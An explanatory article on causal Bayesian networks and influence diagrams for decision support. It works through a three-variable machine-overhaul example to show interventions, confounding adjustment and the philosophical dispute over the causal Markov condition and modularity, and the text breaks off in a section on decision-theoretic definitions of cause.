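# Causal Bayesian Networks for Decision Support: Cause and Effect, Probability and Thin Expert Knowledge

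## What is a causal Bayesian network, and how does it represent a decision?

A causal Bayesian network models an uncertain situation with a graph and a set of probabilities. The graph has a node for each thing that can vary, such as whether a machine is worn or whether it breaks down, and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The probabilities give the chance of each effect under every combination of its causes. With the graph and probabilities, we can calculate how likely any event in the model is given what we have observed, and how likely it would be if someone intervened to change something. If we also include the costs of the possible outcomes, we can use the model to compare the options in a decision.

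Bayesian networks, which include causal ones, have long been used in practice. Van Gerven's *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Support* (2007) describes Pathfinder, a system that doctors used to distinguish more than 60 lymph node diseases based on more than 130 features. Rahul and Chowdhury's *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) reviews models of ageing water mains, disrupted ports and new product launches. These models have dozens of variables, but an example with three is enough to show the ideas behind them.

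### Variables, arrows and probability tables

A firm owns a machine that may or may not need an overhaul. Three variables describe the situation, each with two states. Wear (W) is whether the machine is worn or sound today. Overhaul (O) is whether the firm's mechanics overhauled the machine in response or left it alone. Failure (F) is whether the machine breaks down within the following year.

An arrow runs from W to O because the mechanics inspect the machines and tend to overhaul the worn ones. Arrows also run from W to F and from O to F, since both a machine's condition and the mechanics' work affect whether it breaks down. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing into it. W has no parents, O has one (W), and F has two (W and O).

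Each variable then gets a probability table, often called a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its states for every combination of its parents' states. Wear has no parents, so its table is a single number: P(W) = 0.5, meaning that half of such machines are worn. For the overhaul there are two numbers, P(O | worn) = 0.8 and P(O | not worn) = 0.2, where the vertical bar reads "given". The table for failure has four rows:

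| Condition | What the mechanics did | Probability of failure within a year |
|---|---|---|
| worn | overhauled it | 0.30 |
| worn | left it | 0.60 |
| sound | overhauled it | 0.05 |
| sound | left it | 0.10 |

An overhaul halves the risk of failure whether the machine is worn or sound, and a worn machine is six times as likely to fail as a sound one that had the same treatment.

That is a complete Bayesian network. The textbook definition, for example in *Probabilistic Networks* (Kjærulff and Madsen, 2013), requires only a set of variables, a graph of arrows without loops, and one probability table for each variable given its parents. Without loops, following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Since wear can cause a breakdown and a breakdown can cause wear, modellers usually avoid a loop by dating the variables. Here W is wear today and F is failure in the next twelve months,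 and any wear that results from the failure would be a separate, later variable.

### The product rule

Each table is local, covering only one variable and its parents. Calculation requires the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every complete combination of states. Under the product rule, each of these probabilities is the product of one entry from each variable's table, the entry that matches the states of that variable and its parents.

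$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

For the machine this is P(W, O, F) = P(W) × P(O | W) × P(F | W, O). The probability that a machine is worn, that the mechanics overhauled it and that it fails anyway is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.12. All eight combinations follow in the same way:

| Condition | What the mechanics did | Probability of this pair | ...and it fails | ...and it does not fail |
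|---|---|---|---|---|
| worn | overhauled it | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.280 |
| worn | left it | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| sound | overhauled it | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| sound | left it | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.360 |

The rule holds because of conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y does not change the probability of X: P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z). One can always write a joint distribution as a product in which each variable depends on *all* the variables before it in some order. A Bayesian network keeps only the parents in each factor, which is valid if each variable is conditionally independent of its other predecessors given its parents. Leaving out an arrow means assuming this independence.

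Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, a paper from the late 1980s, give the example of rain, a wet pavement and a man who slips. Arrows run from rain to wet pavement and from wet pavement to slipping, but not from rain to slipping, because rain makes a fall more likely only by wetting the pavement. Someone who already knows the pavement is wet learns nothing more about the fall from hearing that it rained.

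In larger graphs, one can find such independences by checking every path between two variables. A chain, like the one from rain to slipping, closes when one learns the middle variable, and a path through a shared cause closes when one learns that cause. A path on which two arrows meet head to head starts out closed and opens when one learns the variable they point to. For example, rain and a broken pipe both wet the pavement but are otherwise unrelated, so the path between them opens only when one learns that the pavement is wet. Two variables are independent when every path between them is closed. Geiger and Pearl proved that this criterion, called d-separation, identifies all and only the independences that follow from the way the graph was built.

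### How many numbers the rule saves

In the machine example, the network needs as many numbers as the joint table. The joint table's eight probabilities must sum to 1, so only seven are free, and the network's three tables also hold 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, because every pair of variables shares an arrow and there is no independence to exploit. Suppose the firm also wants to track whether a customer's order goes out late, and that lateness depends only on whether the machine failed. A joint table for the four variables needs 15 numbers, but the network needs only nine, two more than before.

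The gap widens quickly as variables are added. Kjærulff and Madsen include a teaching example about a chest clinic, with eight two-state variables for smoking, a visit to Asia, three diseases and their symptoms. The joint table would need 255 numbers, and the network's tables need 18. *Inference in Graded Bayesian Networks* (2019) includes a network of 24 two-state variables whose joint distribution has 16,777,216 entries and whose tables need 95 numbers.

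Those 95 numbers are unevenly spread. Fifteen of the variables have no parents and need one number each, while three variables with four parents apiece account for 48. A variable with k states needs (k − 1) numbers for every combination of its parents' states, so its table grows exponentially with the number of parents. A two-state variable with four three-state parents needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. (Rahul and Chowdhury use this case but print 27, which is the figure for three such parents.) The reduction in numbers therefore depends on each variable having few direct causes, or on the modeller being willing to treat it as if it did.

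The remaining numbers may also be easier to supply. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, observed that people readily judge how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a given complication, but struggle to judge the probability of many things happening together. He added that someone who hesitates to put a number on a probability can usually say readily whether one thing is relevant to another once a third is known. Pearl ran no experiment to test these observations, but they explain why the method starts with the graph and leaves the numbers for later.

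### Reasoning from effects to causes, and between causes

We can answer any question about the machine from the joint distribution by adding up rows and dividing. Reasoning in the direction of the arrows is called prediction. The four failure entries in the table sum to 0.225, so a machine we know nothing about has a 22.5% chance of breaking down within the year. If we know it is worn, the chance is (0.120 + 0.060) / 0.5 = 0.36, or 36%.

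The same table works backwards. Suppose the machine has failed, and somebody wants to know whether it was worn. Failures of worn machines have probability 0.180 out of a total of 0.225, so

$$P(\text{worn} \mid F) = \frac{0.180}{0.225} = 0.8$$

Observing the failure raises the probability of wear from 0.5 to 0.8. This update follows Bayes' rule, which gives the networks their name. A doctor reasons the same way from symptom to disease.

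Now a colleague looks up the maintenance log and finds that the mechanics had overhauled the machine before it failed. Only two entries are still relevant, 0.120 for worn machines and 0.005 for sound ones:

$$P(\text{worn} \mid F, O) = \frac{0.120}{0.125} = 0.96$$

Learning of the overhaul makes wear more likely because the mechanics, who could see the machine, decide to overhaul worn machines four times as often as sound ones. The overhaul itself did not cause the wear. Failure is also six times as likely in a worn machine as in a sound one given the same treatment. Starting from even odds, multiplying these two ratios gives odds of 24 to 1 that the machine was worn, a probability of 0.96. If the log had recorded that the mechanics left the machine alone, the probability of wear would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.6.

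*A Bayesian Network Approach for Enhancing Security-Focused Decision Support Systems* (Fernández-Martínez, Siddiqui and Daza, 2026) calls this last pattern intercausal reasoning, alongside predictive and diagnostic reasoning. In intercausal reasoning, evidence about one cause of an event changes the probability of another. In most textbook cases the second cause becomes less likely. In Kjærulff and Madsen's example, an apple grower called Apple Jack finds his best tree losing its leaves, which could be due to disease or drought. Each has a prior probability of 0.1. The leaf loss raises the probability of disease to 0.49 and of drought to 0.47. If Jack then learns that there was a drought, the probability of disease falls to 0.11 under their tables, because the drought is enough to explain the leaf loss. Geiger and Pearl call this "explaining away". The machine example differs because an arrow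 links its two causes, and because an overhaul prevents failures and so cannot be a rival explanation for one.

Adding up rows works for eight combinations but is impractical for sixteen million. Practical software works directly with the small tables without writing out the joint table, for example by passing partial results between neighbouring nodes. This is fast when the graph is sparse. For arbitrary graphs, exact calculation is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia article written in 1997, recommends simulation when the estimated running time gets too long.

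### What makes the network causal

The calculations so far did not require the arrows to be causal. In the machine example, we could reverse the arrow between W and O so that it runs from overhaul to wear. The new tables, worked out from the joint distribution, are P(O) = 0.5, P(worn | overhauled) = 0.8 and P(worn | left) = 0.2. The eight joint probabilities stay the same, and so does every answer in the previous section. As a Bayesian network, the reversed version is just as good, but read causally it would mean that overhauling a machine makes it more likely to be worn.

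*A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) closes this gap by defining a causal Bayesian network as a Bayesian network in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first causes the second. Data alone cannot confirm that the arrows are causal, since, as the example shows, different graphs can fit the same distribution. Somebody has to make that claim and defend it. With it, one can calculate the effect of an intervention, that is, of setting a variable from outside. According to *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026), such calculations are valid as long as the arrows follow the true direction of cause and effect.

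### Where the idea came from

Graphs of this sort go back at least to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who used them in 1921, but the version for decisions came out of decision analysis in the 1970s. Analysts at the time drew decision trees, which quickly grow too large because they branch at every choice and every chance event. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) recall in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* that the alternative, the influence diagram, was first used in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to work out the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected there. The region had too many scenarios for a tree. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the method in a 1981 technical report, which no journal published until 2005, as Horvitz (2005) notes in *From the Guest Editor…*.

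Artificial intelligence researchers arrived at the same kind of graph by a different route. Van Gerven recounts that the builders of early medical expert systems had rejected probability, partly because a full joint distribution required more numbers than anyone could supply. They used their own scoring schemes instead, some of which gave different diagnoses depending on the order in which the user entered the findings. In the 1980s Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, and others showed that conditional independence reduces the numbers required to a manageable amount, and Pearl's "belief networks" soon became the standard. His retrospective, *Influence Diagrams* (2005), attributes the earlier diagrams' mild influence on automated reasoning to their lack of a formal basis for such things as independence and efficient calculation. The causal interpretation came last. *A Bayesian Approach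 to Learning Causal Networks* (2013), a paper from 1995, credits it to work in the early 1990s by Pearl and Thomas Verma and by Peter Spirtes and colleagues, and says it is useful for predicting the effects of interventions. This interpretation has spread slowly. Of the applied management studies that Rahul and Chowdhury reviewed for their 2026 paper, only two used Pearl's rules for calculating those effects.

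### From network to influence diagram

The machine network describes what mechanics did and what happened afterwards, but it does not include a decision still to be made. An influence diagram represents that decision by adding two kinds of node to the Bayesian network. A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, lists the options open to the decision-maker. It has no probability table because the decision-maker will choose its state. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, gives a value or cost for each combination of its parents' states.

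Suppose the firm takes the choice away from the mechanics and gives it to a manager in the head office. The overhaul O turns from a chance variable into her decision node, with the options "overhaul" and "leave". A utility node for costs receives arrows from O and F. An overhaul costs 10 and a failure costs 100, both in thousands of euros, so the four possible totals are:

| | Machine fails | Machine does not fail |
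|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 110 | 10 |
| Leave | 100 | 0 |

The arrow from W to O is an information arrow, because it points into a decision node. Such arrows show what the decision-maker knows before choosing. *Integrating Logical and Probabilistic Reasoning for Decision Making* (2013, but dating from the 1980s) gives the example of a person who can go on a picnic, work or sleep. An arrow from the weather to that decision means that the person knows the weather when deciding, not that the weather determines the choice.

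An arrow from W to O would thus mean that the manager knows whether the machine is worn. Unlike the mechanics, she never sees it, so we remove the arrow. We also remove the table with 0.8 and 0.2, because it recorded the habits of the mechanics, who no longer make the decision. We keep the four failure probabilities and P(W) = 0.5, which is now her only information about wear. If she sent someone to inspect the machine, the result would become a new chance variable, with a causal arrow from wear and an information arrow to her decision.

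The rule for choosing is to weight the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and take the option with the lowest total. In symbols, the expected cost of an option o is

$$EC(o) = \sum_f C(o, f) \times P(f \text{ if the decision-maker chooses } o)$$

where f runs over "fails" and "does not fail" and C(o, f) is the entry in the cost table. Kjærulff and Madsen state the same rule in terms of utility, where the best option has the highest expected value. They apply it to a classic problem from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, about a prospector who must decide whether to drill for oil. The hole is dry with probability 0.5, wet with probability 0.3 and soaking with probability 0.2, and after drilling costs these bring in −70, 50 and 200 thousand respectively. Drilling is therefore worth 0.5 × (−70) + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 20 thousand on average, against nothing for walking away,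 and the prospector should drill.

An information arrow can change that. For 10 thousand, the prospector can order a seismic sounding and see the result before deciding whether to drill. The result is a diffuse, open or closed pattern, which gives some evidence of how much oil there is. A diffuse pattern makes a dry hole so likely that drilling would lose about 30 thousand on average, so the best plan is to pay for the sounding and drill unless the pattern is diffuse. This plan earns 22.5 thousand on average, after paying for the sounding. Solving an influence diagram generally produces a plan like this, with an action for each thing the decision-maker might have learned before acting.

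Using expected cost in euros means treating a 10% risk of losing 100 thousand as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 10 thousand. This is acceptable for a large firm and adequate for the machine example, but it may not suit a small firm that a single breakdown could bankrupt. That firm should put a utility function that penalises large losses more heavily into the utility node. The justification for averaging comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that anyone who accepts five principles of rational preference will choose as though maximising some expected utility.

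The manager can therefore fill in everything in the formula except the probability of failure under each option. She can't simply take it from the firm's maintenance log, which shows how often machines broke down with and without an overhaul, because the mechanics chose which machines to overhaul after seeing them. Her decision would be an intervention, made without seeing the wear.

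## Why does a decision need causes and not only correlations?

The firm's maintenance log dates from the years when the mechanics chose which machines to overhaul. Of the machines they overhauled, 25% broke down within a year (0.125 out of 0.5 in the joint distribution), compared with 20% of those they left alone. Overhauls therefore look slightly harmful, although they halve the risk of failure for worn and sound machines alike. The overhauled machines broke down more often because 80% of them were worn, compared with 20% of the others. Halving the risk was not enough to make up for that difference.

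The 25% is still the correct probability of failure for an insurer who knows only that the mechanics overhauled a certain machine. The manager needs a different probability because she, rather than the mechanics, is choosing which machines to overhaul.

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, makes the same distinction with an imaginary case. If a genetic factor caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself did no harm, smoking would still be a good predictor of cancer, but quitting would not lower anyone's risk. Shachter (2013), in a paper written with David Heckerman in 1994, observed that a correlation between smoking and lung cancer does not by itself show that starting to smoke would be dangerous for a non-smoker. Standard statistical models have the same limitation. Cox (2021), in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, fits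 a regression in which fathers' heights account for about 7.5% of the variation in their adult children's heights. If tall men tended to marry tall women and only the mother's height mattered, the regression would predict just as well, though the father's height would have no effect.

### Setting a variable instead of observing it

Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention in which someone sets X to the value x from outside, whereas X = x means only that X has that value. *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* (2025) adds the condition that the intervention leaves all other variables in the model undisturbed. Variables downstream of X may still respond to its new value, but through the same mechanisms as before.

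In the graph, an intervention removes every arrow that points into X, because X no longer depends on its usual causes. In the calculation, it removes one factor from the product rule, namely the table of the variable that someone has set. The other factors stay as they are. This is the truncated product rule:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid do(X_k = x_k)) = \prod_{i \neq k} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

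The truncated product applies to combinations in which X_k has the value it was set to, and all other combinations get probability 0. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines a Bayesian network as causal if the truncated product gives the right result for every possible intervention.

For the machine, deleting the mechanics' table P(O | W) leaves P(W) × P(F | W, O). Adding up over worn and sound machines gives the probability of failure under each option:

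$$P(F \mid do(\text{overhaul})) = 0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.175$$

$$P(F \mid do(\text{leave})) = 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.35$$

An overhaul that the manager orders halves the risk of failure. The expected costs follow from the price of an overhaul (10) and of a failure (100), in thousands of euros:

| Failure probabilities taken from | Failure if overhauled | Failure if left | Expected cost of overhauling | Expected cost of leaving | Cheaper option |
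|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the log, as it stands | 0.25 | 0.20 | 35 | 20 | leave |
| the truncated product | 0.175 | 0.35 | 27.5 | 35 | overhaul |

A manager who went by the log would leave the machine alone, expecting to pay 20. She would in fact pay 35 on average.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9, and on other days each of these has probability 0.1. Bananas don't cause migraines, and she can't tell whether she has the deficiency. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. Migraines occur on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and 12% of the days when she doesn't, so if she goes by the correlation, eating is worth about −12 and abstaining about −2.4. If she treats eating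 the banana as an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way. Eating is then worth −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she is better off eating the banana.

Calling a choice an intervention can mislead, though, because, as Papineau points out, real choices often depend on things that also affect the outcome. Wealthy parents are more likely to choose expensive schools, and their children have other advantages in exams, so records of parents' choices make the schools look more effective than they are. The manager's choice doesn't depend on wear, because she never sees the machine. If the mechanics started phoning her about worn machines, the records of her decisions would become as misleading as the records of theirs. The do-notation describes the calculation someone should make when choosing, but people's actual choices may depend on other things.

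### The same records fit the opposite arrow

The calculation relied on the arrow from wear to overhaul. A consultant might instead draw the arrow from overhaul to wear, since careless work can damage a machine. The reversed network, with a 0.8 chance of wear after an overhaul and 0.2 without one, has the same joint distribution as the original, so even a log of a million machines would fit both equally well.

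The two graphs differ as soon as someone intervenes. In the consultant's graph the overhaul has no parents, so the truncated product drops only P(O) and keeps P(W | O):

$$P(F \mid do(\text{overhaul})) = 0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.25$$

$$P(F \mid do(\text{leave})) = 0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.20$$

If the consultant is right that an overhaul makes a machine more likely to be worn, these raw figures from the log are also the true effects. The expected costs are then 35 thousand euros for overhauling a machine and 20 thousand for leaving it, so a manager who trusts the consultant leaves it. If the wear came first, leaving the machine costs 35 thousand euros and overhauling it costs 27.5 thousand, so the manager's decision loses 7.5 thousand euros per machine. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that the effect of an intervention is encoded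 in the causal model that generates a distribution, not in the distribution itself.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. According to the lecture slides *causal week 1*, two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, which are variables that two arrows point into. Only colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other count. In the machine example every pair of variables is linked, so there are no such colliders, and all six graphs, one for each ordering of the three variables, are equivalent.

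With fewer links, data can sometimes determine which way the arrows point. Suppose X and Z each correlate with Y. If X and Z are also correlated with each other but become independent once Y is known, three graphs remain possible: a chain from X through Y to Z, the reverse chain, or Y as a common cause of X and Z. But if X and Z are independent and become correlated only once Y is known, both arrows must point into Y. This assumes there are no hidden common causes.

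Even for the machine, a little extra knowledge is enough:

- **Dates.** If the mechanics noted the wear before they decided on the overhaul, the overhaul can't have caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem by Pearl under which time order identifies the whole graph. It requires that the model omits no common causes, that every combination of states has some positive probability, and that every arrow makes a difference to the probabilities.
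- **A further variable.** Suppose mechanics do fewer overhauls in the holiday season, and that the season has nothing else to do with wear. If overhauls cause wear, machines should then be less worn in that season. If wear causes overhauls, the season should make no difference to wear. Papineau uses this kind of variable to show how additional correlations can settle a direction.
- **An experiment.** If a coin toss decides which machines the mechanics overhaul, 17.5% of the overhauled machines and 35% of the others should fail on the original graph. On the consultant's graph the figures should be 25% and 20%.

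Other methods infer causal direction from the shape of the relationship between two variables, for instance when one is a linear function of the other plus noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these methods don't help with variables that have a few separate states, like those of the machine, unless one assumes something about the form of the relationship.

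The second method on the list, using a further variable, relies on causes being correlated with their effects. They usually are, but a cause can affect the same outcome in two ways that cancel out. Papineau cites an example by Germund Hesslow in which birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis but also lower it by preventing pregnancies, which also carry a risk. If the two effects were exactly equal, women on the pill would have thromboses no more often than other women, and someone relying on the correlations would wrongly conclude that the pill has no influence on thrombosis. Exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence, but near-cancellation is more of a worry because it can look the same in a small sample.

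### Adjusting for a common cause

If the log records wear, the manager can find the effect of an overhaul without running an experiment. She looks up the failure rates for worn and sound machines separately, then averages them with the proportions of worn and sound machines in the whole fleet:

$$P(F \mid do(O)) = \sum_w P(F \mid O, w) \times P(w)$$

The truncated product gave this same sum. The raw rate of 25% is also an average of 0.30 and 0.05, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the proportions among the machines that the mechanics chose to overhaul. Adjustment uses weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for both options, so it compares them on the same mix of machines. An overhaul lowers the probability of failure by 30 percentage points in a worn machine and by 5 in a sound one, or 17.5 on average.

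In a larger graph, the manager has to work out which variables to adjust for. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) sets out the usual test, the back-door criterion. A back-door path is a path between the action and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the action, such as the path from the overhaul back to wear and on to failure. A set of variables is suitable for adjustment if it closes every back-door path and includes no effects of the action.

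The rule against adjusting for effects of the action matters here. If the consultant were right and overhauls caused wear, adjusting for wear would hide the damage that overhauls do through it. The manager would get 0.175 and 0.35 again and order the overhaul, at a true expected cost of 35, compared with 20 for leaving. That loss of 15 is twice the loss from the opposite mistake. Adjustment is therefore not always a safe precaution, because whether it corrects a bias or creates one depends on the direction of the arrow between overhaul and wear.

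The criterion can also save work. Suppose the mechanics decide which machines to overhaul only from a recorded vibration reading, which depends on wear. The back-door path then runs from the overhaul to the reading, to wear, and to failure. Adjusting for the reading closes this path, so the manager doesn't need measurements of wear. She can also ignore other causes of failure, such as the operators' skill or the quality of the oil, as long as they had no influence on which machines the mechanics overhauled. Papineau stresses that studies would be hopeless if they had to include every cause of an outcome, whereas including every common cause is often feasible.

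### When nobody recorded the common cause

Now suppose the log has no data on wear or vibration. The manager knows that the mechanics overhauled half of the machines, and that 25% of those failed, compared with 20% of the others. How much can she learn from this about the effect of an overhaul without further assumptions?

She can learn very little from the log alone about how an overhaul affects failure. Overhauled machines that failed make up 12.5% of the fleet. Half of the fleet was never overhauled, and the log is consistent with all of those machines surviving the year after an overhaul or all of them failing. The probability of failure if she orders an overhaul could therefore be anything from 0.125 to 0.625. By the same reasoning, the probability if she leaves the machine lies between 0.10 and 0.60. The expected cost is then between 22.5 and 72.5 for overhauling and between 10 and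 60 for leaving. A longer log would not narrow these ranges, because it still would not record what would have happened to each machine under the treatment it did not get.

Researchers draw a hidden common cause as a double-headed arrow between the two variables it affects. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for working out, from a graph with such arrows, whether the recorded variables determine the effect of an intervention. If they do, the effect is identifiable. The effect isn't identifiable if the graph has only an overhaul, a failure and a double-headed arrow between them, so the manager needs more information. She can ask the mechanics to estimate how wear affects failure and how common it is, start recording the wear or the readings, or assign some overhauls at random. Random assignment removes the arrow from wear to overhaul, whether or not anyone knows that wear is the problem.

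Disciplines differ on how much to worry about hidden common causes. According to Papineau, epidemiologists and social scientists tend to think that a careful choice of variables can often deal with them. Enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials, and econometricians are somewhere in between. It makes more sense for a firm to ask who made the past decisions and what they knew that the log leaves out. In the machine example, asking this identifies wear as a hidden common cause.

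### The two assumptions, and the dispute about them

The truncated product depends on two assumptions. The first, the causal Markov condition, is that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. This justifies multiplying the small tables together. The second, modularity, is that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. This justifies deleting the table for overhauls and keeping the tables for wear and failure.

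The Markov condition follows mathematically if each variable depends on its parents and on other influences that are independent across variables. A hidden common cause violates the condition, and a variable that is too coarse can too. The model's wear variable has two states, but real wear comes in degrees. If the mechanics could see which worn machines were in the worst shape and overhauled those first, the 0.30 in the failure table would come from the worst machines and the 0.60 from milder cases. The table would then understate the benefit of overhauling a worn machine, even though the log had a column for wear.

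Modularity lets the manager reuse her model when something changes. If the firm bought sturdier machines that wore out less often but otherwise behaved the same, she would need to change only P(W). Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision problems of the type they studied, any agent that keeps choosing well under a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Their theorem covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, such as classifying an image, so it does not strictly apply to an overhaul.

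The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that either assumption holds in general. Her counterexample to the Markov condition is a factory process that makes a pollutant whenever it makes a chemical. Suppose the process works on 80% of runs, purely by chance. The run is the common cause of both products, but knowing that it took place does not make them independent, because they always appear together. A network with separate probability tables for the two would lead a manager to expect the chemical without the pollutant on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of runs, when this never happens.

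Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues against modularity using the example of a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves, which pushes up the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. The lever is bolted to the rack, so nothing inside a working toaster can move the rack without moving the lever, yet the lever causes the rack to move. She adds that if modularity were part of what causation means, nobody could build a bomb that is impossible to defuse. These arguments target the version of modularity in which every effect has a cause of its own that affects nothing else in the system. The truncated product uses a different version, in which some other arrangement must exist that changes one law and keeps all the others. She sees no reason to assume that version either, but does not argue against it at length there.

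Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, also philosophers, defend both assumptions by appealing to what causal knowledge is for. Cartwright quotes Hausman's remark that people need a notion of causation "because human beings are actors, not just spectators". In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argue that the Markov condition is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects, so anyone who gives up the condition must give up that idea too. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) add that a violation would be a spontaneous correlation, one that no causal connection accounts for, and that people who manipulate things do not expect such correlations.

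Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, conceded that Cartwright's criticism of their 1999 proof exposed gaps in the argument, and they rebuilt it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, objects that the rebuilt proof is invalid and that its premise isn't about using causes to manipulate effects. On her reading, the premise says that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, which is a weaker claim because some causal relations might never pass the test.

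The manager doesn't need to wait for the outcome. Hausman and Woodward have the stronger argument on one point that matters in practice, which is that randomised trials rely on a special case of the Markov condition. A researcher who assigns a drug by lot and sees more recoveries infers that the drug works, because if it didn't, the lottery and the recoveries should be unrelated. Someone who accepts the results of trials therefore can't reject the condition entirely.

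Cartwright is right that none of this guarantees that the assumptions hold in a particular case. Her alternative is to find out what else an action does besides changing the cause of interest. Medical researchers can't give patients a drug without also making them feel cared for, which may help them recover, so they give the control group a dummy treatment that makes them feel cared for too. This lets the researchers allow for the effect of feeling cared for, even though they can't remove it.

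The machine example has an extra route of this sort too. The mechanics used to overhaul half the fleet. If the manager orders an overhaul for every machine, their workload doubles, and they may do worse work because they are rushed. The failure table would then no longer hold, although she meant to change only the rule for choosing machines. If the probability of failure after an overhaul rose from 0.175 to 0.25, the expected cost would reach 35 and overhauling would lose its advantage. She can model this by adding a workload variable, with an arrow from her decision to workload and another from workload to failure. For the factory, she can merge the chemical and the pollutant into one variable with a state for each combination. Both repairs require somebody who knows the shop floor well enough to notice the problem, but neither requires modularity or the Markov condition to hold for all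 causes.

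## Could a decision model manage without causal arrows?

Ronald Howard and James Matheson, who devised influence diagrams, thought a decision model could do without causal arrows. They held that an arrow between two chance variables records only that one is relevant to the probability of the other. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, a 1993 paper (Druzdzel and Simon, 2013), gives the argument behind this view. The arrow can't stand for causation because Bayes' rule can reverse it, and a cause and its effect can't be reversed.

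The manager's diagram illustrates this. It has arrows into failure from wear and from her decision. If we reverse the arrow between wear and failure, her decision still changes the probability of failure (0.175 with an overhaul, 0.35 without), and the model now gives the probability of wear after each outcome. A machine that failed was worn with probability 0.86 whether or not she ordered an overhaul. A machine that survived was worn with probability 0.42 after an overhaul and 0.31 without one. The reversed arrow makes no sense causally, because next year's breakdown can't cause today's wear. But the expected costs are still 27.5 with an overhaul and 35 without, so she still orders it. She could even delete wear from the diagram, since it affects the expected costs only through the two failure probabilities.

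Those two numbers now encode her causal knowledge. They are the probabilities of failure if *she* orders or withholds an overhaul, and they differ from the 25% and 20% in the log. According to Druzdzel and Simon, decision analysts can leave causation out of the diagram because they list every option in advance and the decision-maker, who knows what each option does, supplies the probabilities. Someone who knows that moving a barometer's needle won't change the weather will give the same probability of rain whether or not she moves it. Druzdzel and Simon object that this only moves the problem from the formalism to the conversation between analyst and client.

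The analysts are right that a decision model can manage without causal arrows when a well-informed client faces a single decision. This approach fails if the client takes her numbers from the log, because nothing in the diagram would reveal the mistake.

### Options that nobody listed

Druzdzel and Simon agree with the analysts about prediction. We can predict the barometer reading very well from the weather, and we can predict the weather from the reading, so the direction of the arrow makes no difference to a forecaster or a diagnostician. The direction matters once somebody changes a mechanism. Their second example is a government that considers banning foods high in cholesterol because people who eat them have more heart disease. Unless the government knows how eating cholesterol affects blood cholesterol, and how blood cholesterol affects the heart, it can predict at best that people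 will eat less cholesterol.

A human policy-maker might supply this knowledge from memory. A program that generates its own options cannot ask a client, and Druzdzel and Simon conclude that it needs causal relations in the model itself. Suppose the firm's software generates an alternative to the overhaul, replacing the worn parts, which would make any machine sound. The two diagrams agreed about every option on the original list, but they give different results for this one. With the causal arrow from wear to failure, the software calculates a failure probability of 0.10 for a refurbished machine that gets no overhaul, so refurbishing beats the overhaul at any price below 17.5 thousand euros. With the reversed arrow, changing the wear has no effect on failure, so the probability stays at 0.35 and the software rejects refurbishing even if it is free.

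Druzdzel and Simon make the same point with equations. In their small model of road deaths, one equation sets the share of drunk drivers, another links drunk drivers to accidents, and a third links accidents to the death rate. Each equation describes one mechanism. If a law makes seat belts compulsory, we add belt use to the third equation and leave the others alone. If we replace the first equation with the sum of the first and third, the new set has the same solutions, but accidents and deaths now appear together in two equations, and it is no longer clear which of them the seat-belt law changes. Identifying the set with one mechanism per equation requires someone who knows how roads and cars work, because the two sets are algebraically equivalent.

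### Causes defined by decisions

Both sides so far have taken the meaning of "cause" for granted. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, a 1995 paper by Heckerman and Shachter (2013), defines it using the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's theory, a person chooses an alternative, the world is in some unknown state, and the alternative and the state together determine the outcome. A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in each possible state of the world, it would have the same value whichever alternative the person chose. Otherwise it is responsive.

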